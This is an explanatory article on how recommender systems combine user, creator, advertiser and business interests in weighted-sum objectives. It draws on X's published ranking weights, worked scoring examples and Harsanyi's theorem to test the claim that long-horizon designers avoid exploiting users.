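# Designer objectives in long-horizon recommendation: weighted sums, changing weights and short-term exploitation of users

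## What is a designer objective, and what is claimed about it?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person to see, such as posts in a social media feed, films on a streaming service or products in a shop. Researchers call the firm that operates the system the designer. Users want something worth their time, creators and sellers want an audience, advertisers pay for attention, and the firm needs revenue. The designer objective is the quantity that combines these interests and that the designer tries to maximize over time. It is usually a weighted sum, in which the designer puts a number on each interest, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results.

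Many people who build or study these systems assume that such an objective is generally good for users. Researchers at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, state this assumption in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a rational designer whose long-term view and legal obligations discourage it from harming users. If they are right, much of users' protection comes from the firm's concern for the long term. Judging that claim requires knowing what the weighted sum contains and where the system uses it.

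### How a recommender works

A large platform may hold billions of items, too many to examine individually for each visit, so the software narrows them down in stages. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide from an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes the usual order. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then makes a fast, rough selection from the rest. In an example from Pinterest engineers, this selection is on the order of 2,000 items per request (*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, 2026).

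Next, in the ranking stage, machine-learning models estimate how likely the user is to take each of several actions on every candidate item, such as clicking, saving, commenting or hiding it. These observable actions are called engagement. The ranking formula multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds the products into one score, and the items with the highest scores go to the top. A last stage, re-ranking, adjusts the order, for instance to stop one source from filling the page. According to Meta's public description, Facebook's feed uses more than 100 prediction models and adds advertisements after scoring the posts.

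Suppose, as an invented example, that a designer gives a click a weight of 1, a reply 4 and a hide −20. Post A has a 30% chance of a click, 1% of a reply and 1% of a hide, so it scores 0.30 + 0.04 − 0.20 = 0.14. Post B has a 20% chance of a click, 3% of a reply and 0.2% of a hide, so it scores 0.20 + 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.28. B ranks first, although A is more likely to be clicked. If the designer drops the penalty for hides, A scores 0.34 and B scores 0.32, so A ranks first even though the predictions haven't changed.

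The platform then logs what the user did and retrains its models on the log. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) treats this as a feedback loop in which recommended content is an input to users and creators, and their purchases, viewing time and new posts are used to update the model. A recommendation therefore affects more than whether the user clicks. It changes the data used for later predictions, and it may change what people want and what creators make. Because these effects are delayed, it matters how far ahead a designer looks.

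### Three things that people call "the objective"

Strictly speaking, the designer objective is what the firm wants over years. According to *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025), firms aim for long-term commercial value as well as immediate revenue, because a large and loyal user base can bring in more money later. But that aim doesn't help a platform choose one post for one person. Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that nobody has a good way to measure how a single choice affects long-run revenue or loyalty. Platforms use engagement instead because it gives feedback on every item. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for something they can't measure directly.

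Firms also need an experiment metric, a number by which to judge changes to the system. They typically run an A/B test, which gives a random group of users the new version and compares them with everyone else. Retention, the probability that a user is still using the service in the next period, would be an obvious measure, but it moves slowly. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022) reports that Netflix found it hard to trace changes in retention to changes in its recommender, partly because retention was already high and a test would need very many users. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, describes Netflix's compromise between a "north star", the outcome experimenters care about, which responds too weakly for a typical test to detect, and a proxy that responds more readily. Chou's method gives the north star more weight as the test gains statistical power,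 and less as the proxy gets better.

The proxy can itself be a weighted sum. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix staff built one from component metrics and checked it against 123 past tests. The company then computed it for 257 tests. This proxy is separate from the ranking formula, which orders items within a single request and has its own terms and weights.

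Ranking weights can change with the period over which a goal is measured as well as with the goal itself, so a heavier weight on clicks does not necessarily mean that the firm values clicks more. *DCEO* (2026), a study of search in online shopping, trained a system to set the weights of the ranking formula and varied only the goal. When the goal was clicks over four days, the system put nearly all the weight on predicted clicks. When the goal was purchases, much of the weight moved to predictions of buying. *DCEO* then fixed the goal as the value of goods sold and lengthened the period over which it was counted from one day to four. The average weight on clicks rose from 0.331 to 0.404, which the paper interprets as a push towards exploration, because users who click more look at more products.

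Engineers can also pick ranking weights by plain search. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a team that tunes them outside the prediction model, looking for settings that improve retention while immediate engagement stays level. In both cases the weights are a means to a further goal. Outsiders tend to see only the weights, if they see anything. Twitter published a set of ranking weights, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* examines, but Moehring and colleagues found no platform that disclosed the metrics it uses to judge its recommender systems and the teams that design them.

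### The general form

Herlihy and colleagues describe a system in which user *i* gives an input in period *t*, such as a search query, and receives an output, such as a page of recommended items. The user's utility from the output, $u_{i,t}$, depends on the input, the output itself and the user's intention at that moment. The designer does not observe the intention or the utility, so it estimates the utility as $\hat u_{i,t}$, using preferences it has inferred, perhaps wrongly, and whatever sparse feedback the user gives.

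The designer's reward, in their description, is often a weighted sum of these estimates across users and periods, combined with business metrics. They give it in words. With separate terms for creators and advertisers, and with discounting for delay, one can write it as

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\left(\sum_i w_{i,t}\,\hat u_{i,t}+\sum_c v_{c,t}\,\hat g_{c,t}+\sum_a z_{a,t}\,\hat h_{a,t}+\sum_k b_{k,t}\,m_{k,t}\right)\right]$$

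Here $\hat g_{c,t}$ is the estimated benefit to creator *c*, $\hat h_{a,t}$ is the estimated benefit to advertiser *a*, and $m_{k,t}$ is a business metric such as revenue. The weights are *w*, *v*, *z* and *b*. *T* is the last period the designer counts, and γ is the discount factor. The objective uses an expectation, $\mathbb{E}$, because the designer chooses before knowing how people will respond.

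In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, a research agenda from Google, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) borrow the economists' term "social choice function" for a rule that trades off the interests of different parties in this way. They like such a rule because it forces designers to state whose benefit they will give up for whose. They also observe that designers of most recommenders rarely try to assess anyone's true utility and rely on proxies such as return visits. A designer can therefore maximise *J* perfectly and still serve users badly if $\hat u$ is a poor estimate of $u$.

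The size of the user's weight also matters, even when it is positive. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with two advertisers and five users, in which the platform decides how much influence each advertiser gets. With both advertisers' weights at 1, a user weight of 5 led to the highest available user utility, 65.62, and a user weight of 0.2 led to the lowest, 60.02. The example is very small and the difference is less than 10%, but user utility was lower even though the platform still gave it positive weight.

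### Horizon, myopia and exploitation

The horizon is how far into the future the designer counts the consequences of a recommendation. The formula can limit it through a small *T*, which excludes everything after a fixed date, or through the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies value once for each period of delay. Small differences in γ can greatly change how much the future counts. If a period is a day, a benefit one year away counts for about 2.5% of the same benefit today when γ is 0.99, and about 69% when γ is 0.999.

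A myopic designer chooses by immediate reward and ignores later effects, which amounts to setting γ to zero. Myopia can hurt users even when the designer cares only about their interests. Boutilier and colleagues give an example in which a platform has two creators and eight users. Five users prefer the first creator's work and three prefer the second's, and either creator will quit if fewer than four users come in a period. A myopic system sends every user to their favourite creator. The second creator gets three visitors and leaves, and from then on three users get work that suits them much less. A system that looked ahead would send one of the five, someone nearly indifferent between the two, to the second creator. Both creators would stay, though that user and the first creator would be slightly worse off.

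A designer exploits a user when it raises its own return by an action that leaves the user worse off. This definition does not depend on time, so a designer might exploit users for a quick gain or as part of a ten-year plan. A myopic choice may also be harmless, as when a service offers the next episode to someone who is enjoying the series.

"Myopic" and "harmful" are thus different properties, and evidence about one does not settle the other. Narayanan gives an example of each. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so a designer who relied on a shorter test would have damaged its own business. Election misinformation may please the people who consume it, while the damage to democracy falls on users and non-users alike. Even a test lasting years might therefore not show more people leaving in the group that saw more of it. A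 longer horizon does not help with harm that the designer's measurements leave out.

Users can be short-sighted as well. *Misalignment, Learning, and Ranking* (2024) considers platforms with long-term aims whose users click on impulse and neglect their deeper interests. A patient designer might serve these users better than one who simply follows their clicks, or might learn to profit from their impulsiveness.

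### The claim, premise by premise

The passage in Herlihy and colleagues is short, and it comes down to four premises:

1. The designer is rational and looks far ahead. It seeks a strategy that maximises long-term benefit, counting immediate and future outcomes, within limits set by computing power, speed, privacy and regulation.
2. One may assume that its objective correlates positively with the expected utility of users, and with that of other parties such as creators and advertisers.
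3. The weights "need not be stationary, uniform, or strictly positive".
4. The long horizon, the attention to future outcomes and the existence of regulation discourage excessively myopic or harmful behaviour that could threaten the platform's long-term viability.

Their example for premise 4 is illegal or harmful content. Serving it might please a small group of malicious users for a while, but other users would then have less reason to take part, and the designer would lose the value of their future visits. A myopic designer would consider only the gain, while a far-sighted one would weigh it against the loss, and the decision would depend on the size of each and on the discount factor. Regulation also discourages such content by restricting some kinds outright.

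This case is about as favourable as one could choose, because the content drives away people the designer wants to keep and the law already forbids some of it. Premise 4 is also narrower than it first appears, since it concerns only behaviour that could threaten the platform. Harm that users don't notice, or that they tolerate because they have no better alternative, may not threaten it.

Premise 3 allows the designer to use weights that are non-stationary, non-uniform or not strictly positive. Non-stationary weights change over time or with the history of events. Non-uniform weights differ between people, so the same gain in utility counts for more when it goes to one user than to another. A weight that is not strictly positive may be zero, in which case the designer ignores that person's utility, or negative, in which case the designer treats the person's loss as a gain. A negative weight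 on a predicted hide in the ranking formula is different, because it keeps unwanted items away from the user. A negative weight on utility can have an innocent reason, since a designer may well want the malicious users in the example to have a worse time, but the premise allows negative weights for other users too.

Premise 2 does not rule them out either, because an objective can correlate positively with users' total utility and still reward the steady exploitation of some users. Take three users whose utilities vary independently and by the same amount, and an objective that gives the first two a weight of 1 and the third a weight of −0.5. The correlation between this objective and the users' total utility is about 0.58, yet making the third user worse off raises the designer's score.

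Premise 1 is open to dispute as a description of actual firms. Boutilier and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most practical recommenders of any importance optimise myopically, one user at a time. Moehring and colleagues give a reason to expect this, which is that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers. But recent engineering work on retention and on goals measured over several days shows that some firms are trying to look further ahead, although four days is still far shorter than the life of a platform.

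Herlihy and colleagues state the four premises as modelling assumptions and do not test any of them. Their paper is about the harms that arise when firms add generative models to recommenders. They acknowledge that efforts to boost engagement can push creators towards clickbait, and that badly matched advertisements can drive users away. They also write that the optimal strategy "is unknowable in the general case", because preferences and behaviour shift over time and the designer's own choices may cause those shifts. A real designer therefore acts on a forecast. If it underestimates how many people an action will drive away, it may take that action however patient it is.

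## How do platforms write the weighted sum in practice?

X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view of a working ranking formula. It is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Weights from the formula became public in 2023 and again in August 2026. Every term in it is something the user might do with a post. X accounts for the interests of advertisers, creators and the firm itself mainly outside the formula, through an auction, adjustments to the finished score and reserved places in the feed.

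### Twitter's weights in 2023

The 2023 release concerned the "For You" feed, which users see when they open the app. A model called the Heavy Ranker estimated how likely a user was to take each of about 15 actions on a post, and the ranking formula combined these estimates. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the formula, lists weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists others, including 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. According to the trade publication Social Media Today, negative feedback meant asking to see less of a post or author, or blocking or muting the author.

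Take two invented posts. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. Their scores are

$$S_A = 0.5(0.10) + 13.5(0.01) = 0.185$$

$$S_B = 0.5(0.02) + 13.5(0.05) = 0.685$$

B scores much higher than A, although the user is five times as likely to like A. If B also has a 0.2% chance of being reported, its score drops by 369 × 0.002 = 0.738, to about −0.05. A report probability of just 0.14%, or about one viewer in 740, would bring B level with A. A 1% chance that the post's author will engage with the user's reply adds 0.75, about four times A's whole score.

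Accounts of the 2023 weights do not fully agree. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports a reading by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. If a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply would then have a weight of 27, twice the 13.5 given above. Twitter may have changed the file, or someone may have confused retweets with likes, since 27 likes at 0.5 each add up to 13.5.

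### The releases of 2026

On 10 January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish within a week all the code that selects ordinary and advertising posts, and to repeat this every four weeks. X published a new version on 20 January, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports, and extended it in May. This version makes predictions with Phoenix, a model X adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by the AI company xAI. Phoenix uses the history of what a user has liked, replied to and shared to estimate how likely the user is to take each action on a new post.

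X (2026) lists 15 such actions in its description of the May code, from liking and replying to muting and reporting. The model is far more powerful than before, but the sum still has the form $\sum_i w_i\,P(\text{action}_i)$. X wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* counts hundreds of such features in the older system.

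The January and May releases did not include the production weights. X stated that likes, reposts and shares count in a post's favour and that blocks, mutes and reports count against it, but this is not enough to predict the order of posts even in the simple example. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of *w*, A scores 0.10 + 0.01*w* and B scores 0.02 + 0.05*w*. A ranks first when *w* is below 2, and B when it is above 2. A reader of the May code knew that both weights were positive, but not whether *w* was above or below 2.

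X supplied the numbers on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists many of them, and Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, gives a fuller table. They differ from the 2023 weights in several places:

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | not listed |
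| Copying the post's link to share it | not listed | 20 |
| Click through to a profile | 12 | 0 |
| "Not interested" | within negative feedback, −74 | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | within negative feedback, −74 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | within negative feedback, −74 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

With the August weights, A scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and B scores 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. B still ranks first, but a report probability of about 0.07%, half the earlier figure, would now bring it level with A. The penalty for a report is smaller than in 2023 but has grown relative to the reward for a reply. A 1% chance that the user will copy the link adds 0.20, as much as a 40% chance of a like.

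Each predicted second that a user spends on a post also has a weight of 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds add as much to the sum as a like predicted with certainty. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, warns against treating the two behaviours as equivalent in practice, because their contribution to a real score depends on how the model scales its predictions. All these terms are forms of engagement, and 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) links engagement to the feed's supply of posts that make people angry.

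### What a weight means

X's weights apply to one viewer's predicted actions, not to the likes and reports a post has already received. People misread this after the August release, when they divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, X's engineers added an explanation to the code the next day. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

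For the same reason, a group cannot simply bury a post by reporting it many times. Reports mainly affect what X recommends to people who behave like those who reported the post, and X counts a negative action for ranking only if the post appeared in the user's home feed.

According to a code comment reported by Foreground Digital, X's weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often the action happens. The actions with the highest weights in the table are therefore not necessarily the ones X values most. For example, copying a link may have a high weight partly because few people do it.

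The figure of 468 is still an exchange rate between reports and likes. If the predictions are accurate, X could replace one selection of posts with another that brings one more report and 468 more likes across all its viewers, and the sum of the scores would stay the same. Engineers who enlarge a weight because an action is rare are therefore also setting how much of another action they will trade for it, whether or not they intend to.

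Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged. A change in one weight therefore has to be compared with the other weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick follows the later releases and finds that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 after 24 November, which Mick describes as a heavier penalty. But the weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to about 79. The weight of sending a post by direct message stayed at 5, so the penalty rose from 8.6 such messages to 11.1. Whether X became stricter about unwanted posts depends on which action is used for the comparison.

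### After the sum

JOPR describes several adjustments that X makes to the weighted sum before using it to order the feed. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the software compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero. The post still ranks below posts with a positive sum and keeps its order relative to others with a negative sum. The compression also lets later multipliers work in the right direction, because multiplying a negative score by 0.75 would raise it.

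X then cuts the score by a quarter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. If post B comes from an account the user doesn't follow, its score falls from 0.26 to 0.195. X also raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. In that case, B would score 1.01 instead of 0.26 with the same predictions. A final step reorders the top posts to avoid putting too many similar ones together, which lowers the total score somewhat.

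X handles much rule-breaking content outside the weighted sum, in a separate system that decides whether to show a post, put it behind a warning or drop it. This system applies 26 more checks when the user does not follow the author, so a post can be shown to followers but withheld from other users. The report weight of −234 is only one part of X's protection against harmful posts, so the weights alone are a poor measure of how cautious the whole system is.

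People at X still set a good deal of the system's policy by hand, although X described it in May as free of most heuristics. The model has replaced the manual work of describing posts and users, but people still decide how much weight a reply gets, how much to lower the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and how much variety the feed must have.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

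The August release lets anyone calculate a score from a set of probabilities. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run some of the systems themselves. They can see which actions count, compare the weights and test what would happen to an invented post.

They cannot obtain the probabilities for a real user and a real post. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the release, notes that X withheld Phoenix's trained parameters and its method for assembling each user's history. X also replaced several thresholds for the severity of rule-breaking with the placeholder 9.99. Those parameters and histories have a large effect. In its analysis of the 2023 code, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that data matter much more than code here. Models with different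 algorithms and the same training data generally behave more alike than models with the same algorithm and different data.

The change to a large learned model may have made some kinds of favouritism harder to find. Gregor Wiedemann points out in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (Leibniz Institute for Media Research) that earlier versions openly contained preferences for Musk's posts and measurements of how Republican and Democratic posts fared. If a transformer, the type of neural network behind Grok, had learned from its training data to favour an author, the published code would not show it.

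Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs exactly what it publishes, as several Slashdot commenters objected. Even if it does, some settings depend on a user's experimental group, so the published value may differ from the one used for a particular feed. The published weights are good evidence about the structure of X's formula and the rough balance within it, but weaker evidence about why one person saw one post.

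### Consumers, providers and the system

The terms in X's formula all describe the viewer, but the post's author and the platform can benefit too. A reply may please the viewer who writes it, give the author an audience and keep both of them on the service for longer. Nobody can divide the 5 points for a reply into separate shares for the viewer, the author and the platform.

Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, offer a vocabulary for such arrangements. They distinguish consumers, who receive the recommendations, from providers, who supply the items or stand behind them, and from the system, meaning the platform itself. Their definition of a purely user-oriented recommender rests on order. If $r_{ui}$ records how much user *u* prefers item *i*, and $f(u,i)$ is the item's score, then

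$$r_{ui}\ge r_{uj}\;\Rightarrow\; f(u,i)\ge f(u,j)$$

A multistakeholder recommender may score an item above another that the user likes as much or more. It may do this to be fair to the item's provider, or because selling the item would earn the platform more.

They classify designs by what each party contributes. A consumer is active when typing a query and passive when recommendations arrive without a request. A provider is active when it specifies the audience it wants, as with promoted posts on social media. It is passive when the platform learns its preferences from its behavior, such as which guests an Airbnb host accepts or refuses. The platform can also ignore providers' preferences and match items to consumers alone.

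According to Abdollahpouri and colleagues, a recommender system may gain nothing from recommending one item over another, receive an aggregate of what the other parties gain, or pursue a target of its own. For instance, an educational site may recommend exercises that fit its curriculum even when a student would prefer others. They note that commercial sites often add such aims through separate "business rules" that change an otherwise personalised list. X's adjustments after the weighted sum resemble these rules.

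### Advertisers

Advertisers usually supply their own value for an advertisement. Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe how search advertising platforms score an advertiser's bid together with the likelihood of a click. The simplest version multiplies the two. An advertiser that bids $2 per click, with a 1% chance of a click, offers an expected $0.02 per appearance. A rival that bids $0.50 with a 5% chance offers $0.025 and wins despite the lower bid. In display advertising auctions, advertisers likewise put a value on a particular placement.

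The click estimate gives users some protection, because an advertisement they are unlikely to click needs a much higher bid to win. It protects them less against advertisements that attract clicks and then disappoint. Unlike a sum in which the designer chooses every weight, the auction also lets an advertiser raise its influence by paying more.

To rank advertisements and ordinary posts in one list, a designer needs a rate at which to convert money into points. With a bid *b* per click and a rate λ, the score of an advertisement could be

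$$S_{\text{ad}}=\lambda\,b\,P(\text{click})+\sum_i w_i\,P(\text{action}_i)$$

Without the second part, the winning advertisement above scores 0.25 at 10 points per dollar, just below post B's August score of 0.26 and well above A's 0.10. At 2 points per dollar it scores 0.05, below both. λ determines how often advertising displaces posts the user would otherwise see.

X's published code instead ranks the posts first and then mixes in the advertisements, using a module that X added to the public code in May. JOPR found that the default method separates posts that an advertiser would be willing to appear beside from those it would rather avoid. It then groups advertisements with acceptable posts, which can change the order of the ordinary posts. Advertisers can therefore affect what comes first in the feed without having a term in the score, and the burden on users comes from the number and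 position of the advertisements. X has not published the auction that chooses the advertisements, although Musk promised in January to release the code for advertising posts as well.

### Creators and the firm's own interests

X also adjusts for creators after computing the sum. One rule prevents an author from filling the page. The author's first post in a batch keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, and no post keeps less than 25%. If one author had four posts as good as B, each with a score of 0.26, the fourth would drop to about 0.09 and rank below post A. This benefits other authors and may benefit a reader who wants variety, but it can also hide a post that the reader would have preferred.

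Another rule helps new authors find an audience. In the August code, a post could qualify if it was less than 24 hours old, had fewer than 1,000 views and came from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers. X could raise the score of one such post to about that of the post in 15th or 16th place. By late November, according to Mick, the follower limit had risen to 50,000, and X showed these posts only to people who read their language. The rule is an exposure target, meaning that the designer reserves some attention for a class of creators and accepts a lower predicted score in that place. This may still benefit users later, because X cannot learn whether people like an author it never shows them.

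The weighted sum can include the firm's income as a commission. Suppose a shopper has a 4% chance of buying one kettle, which earns the shop $5, and a 3.5% chance of buying another, which earns it $6. The expected commissions are $0.20 and $0.21, so a shop that ranks by expected commission puts the second kettle first, though the shopper is more likely to buy the other. If both commissions were $5, ranking by income and ranking by the chance of a purchase would give the same order. A firm paid by commission earns money when customers buy, but unequal commissions can lead it to rank products differently from how customers would.

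A platform can promote growth without making growth features compete with posts. According to JOPR, X puts suggestions of accounts to follow in the sixth place and its own prompts at the top of the feed, so neither has to outscore a post. The formula may also encourage growth, because it gives a weight of 4 to following an author and also weights copying a link, which may bring in people from outside the service. But these actions can also mean that a user found something valuable, so their weights alone do not establish X's motive.

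### Business weights set by hand

The separation between a learned model and hand-set weights is not peculiar to social media. Yan and Li (2026), in *ReAlign*, describe a system for the last stage of recommendation, developed at Intuit Credit Karma, a personal finance company. Instead of scoring each item alone, it scores a whole ordered list. The value of a list *L* for user *u* is

$$r(u,L)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}p(t\mid u,L)\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\hat v^{(k)}(u,I_t)$$

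where $I_t$ is the item in place *t*, *p* is the probability that the user gets far enough down the list to see it, and $\hat v^{(k)}$ is the item's estimated value for objective *k*, such as clicks, watch time, likes or shares.

The model calculates *p* from the estimated chance that the user leaves at each position. If that chance is always 20%, the user sees the first item for certain, the second with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.64. For two items worth 0.3 and 0.1, putting the better one first gives a total of 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.38, compared with 0.34 for the opposite order. The same predicted engagement therefore adds less to the total further down the page.

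Yan and Li criticise systems that collapse different kinds of engagement into a single number through a fixed combination. Their model estimates each kind separately but still compares whole lists using a weighted sum, in which $w_k$ is a "manually specified business importance weight". A second set of weights balances the objectives during training, and the system learns these from the data according to how noisy each objective is. It does not learn the business weights, because data on clicks and watch time cannot determine how much the company should value one relative to the other.

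*ReAlign* also applies its weights at a different stage from X. X multiplies its predictions by the weights each time it scores a post, so an engineer can change the order of the feed by editing a number. *ReAlign* uses the weighted value to train a second model, the generator, which then produces the list directly. Because the generator learns the company's priorities during training, publishing its code would not reveal those priorities, and a change in the weights would presumably require further training before users saw its full effect.

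## What can a weighted sum express, and what does it leave out?

X's feed and *ReAlign* both use weights set by hand, but the decision to add the weighted terms together was a more basic choice. Most people who combine several goals also add them, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning under uncertainty, describes linear weights as "by far the most popular" method. A designer could instead prioritize whoever is worst off, or guarantee each party a minimum. The usual argument for adding is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

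### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns choices under risk. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of a good video and a 30% chance of a dull one. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed group of people and three assumptions:

1. One can rank lotteries for each person by expected utility. Every outcome has a number, and the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average is better for that person.
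2. The overall ranking, which here is the designer's, also works by expected utility.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

$$U=\sum_i a_i u_i + b$$

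If each person has the same expected utility under two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good overall by assumption 3, so the overall value can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values under the two, and by assumption 2 so is the overall value. With a biased coin, both are averages weighted by the coin's probabilities. The overall value must therefore be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant, because no other function averages this way for every mixture.

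The sign of the weights depends on which version of the third assumption is used. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, separates three. If the designer only has to be indifferent whenever everyone else is, the weights can have any sign. If the designer must also accept whatever is at least as good for everyone, no weight is negative. The full assumption makes every weight positive. Herlihy and colleagues allow weights that are not strictly positive, so they have to give up the full version. Their designer may turn down a change that helps one user and harms nobody.

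A negative weight is not always a sign of harm, though. If two users have identical tastes, weights of 2 and −1 produce the same choices as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Pivato's statement rules this out by requiring that, for each person, there are two lotteries that differ only for that person. The weights are then unique up to a common multiple.

A firm that wants revenue for its own sake fits the theorem only if we count the firm, or its shareholders, among the people. Otherwise, the firm violates assumption 3 whenever two feeds are equally good for everyone else and it prefers the one that brings in more revenue.

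The assumption is also harder to defend when people disagree about the probabilities. Suppose two creators each reach 5,000 viewers, and the platform offers a contest that gives the winner 8,000 viewers and the loser none. If each creator believes they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 5,600 viewers and prefers the contest, although their combined audience will fall from 10,000 to 8,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* discusses such "spurious unanimity" with the example of two men who both want a duel because each overrates his chances.

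Another dispute is about whether the theorem's sum is a sum of well-being. The utilities in the sum are numbers constructed from a ranking of lotteries. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these numbers need not measure how well someone is doing. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" was never precise enough to single out a different number. On either view, the theorem supports a sum of clicks and replies only if these closely track the utilities.

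### Weights need a common scale

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how large each weight should be. Multiplying a person's utilities by ten and dividing that person's weight by ten leads to the same choices. "Every user has equal weight" therefore means little until the designer explains how to compare one user's gain with another's.

Suppose that Ann and Bo care equally about what they see and rate posts from 1 to 5. Ann uses the whole scale, while Bo only ever gives 3 or 4. If the platform adds up their ratings, Ann's best and worst posts differ by 4 points and Bo's differ by 1. Ann has four times Bo's influence, although both have a weight of 1. Adding a constant to all of Bo's ratings would not change how the posts rank, because it would raise every post's total equally. Ratings therefore need a common unit for equal weights to give Ann and Bo equal influence, but they don't need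 a common zero.

Boutilier and colleagues point out that much of auction theory avoids this problem by assuming that money measures everyone's gains. Recommenders often can't use payments this way, so their designers have to assume that the estimated utilities are comparable.

### Compromises that no weights select

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A designer who maximises a sum with strictly positive weights always reaches such an outcome, because any option that was better for one party and no worse for the rest would have a higher sum.

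*Multi-Task Learning on Networks* (2021) states this result for weights that may also be zero, but zero weights can cause problems when options tie. Suppose each option is a pair of payoffs, the user's first and the business's second. A designer with a positive weight on the user and none on the business is indifferent between (10, 5) and (10, 0), and may pick the second even though the first is better for the business and no worse for the user. With a negative weight on the business, the designer will pick the second. A party with zero weight may still do well if what benefits it also benefits a party with positive weight, but the designer would sacrifice any amount of its utility for the smallest gain to a party with positive weight.

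The converse is that one can reach every Pareto-optimal outcome with some set of weights, and this can fail. Take the options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the user has weight *w* and the business has weight 1 − *w*, the scores are

$$10w,\qquad 10(1-w),\qquad 4$$

Whatever *w* is, at least one of the first two scores is 5 or more, so the designer never chooses the compromise. Yet the compromise is Pareto-optimal, because switching to either of the others would leave one party 4 points worse off.

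Other formulas do select the compromise. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a test bed for systems that learn to pursue several goals at once, reports that weighted sums work badly on problems of this shape. Its best results came from a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff method. The simple version takes an ideal point, here (10, 10), and picks the option whose largest shortfall from it is smallest. The largest shortfalls are 10, 10 and 6, so it picks the compromise. The drawback is that this method requires an ideal point, which *GraphAllocBench* had to estimate during training.

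If the designer can randomise, the compromise (4, 4) is no longer Pareto-optimal. Tossing a fair coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives (5, 5) on average, which is better for both parties, so the designer loses nothing by using a weighted sum that rejects (4, 4). According to *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020), when random policies are allowed, the Pareto-optimal policies are in general the same as those that are best for some set of weights.

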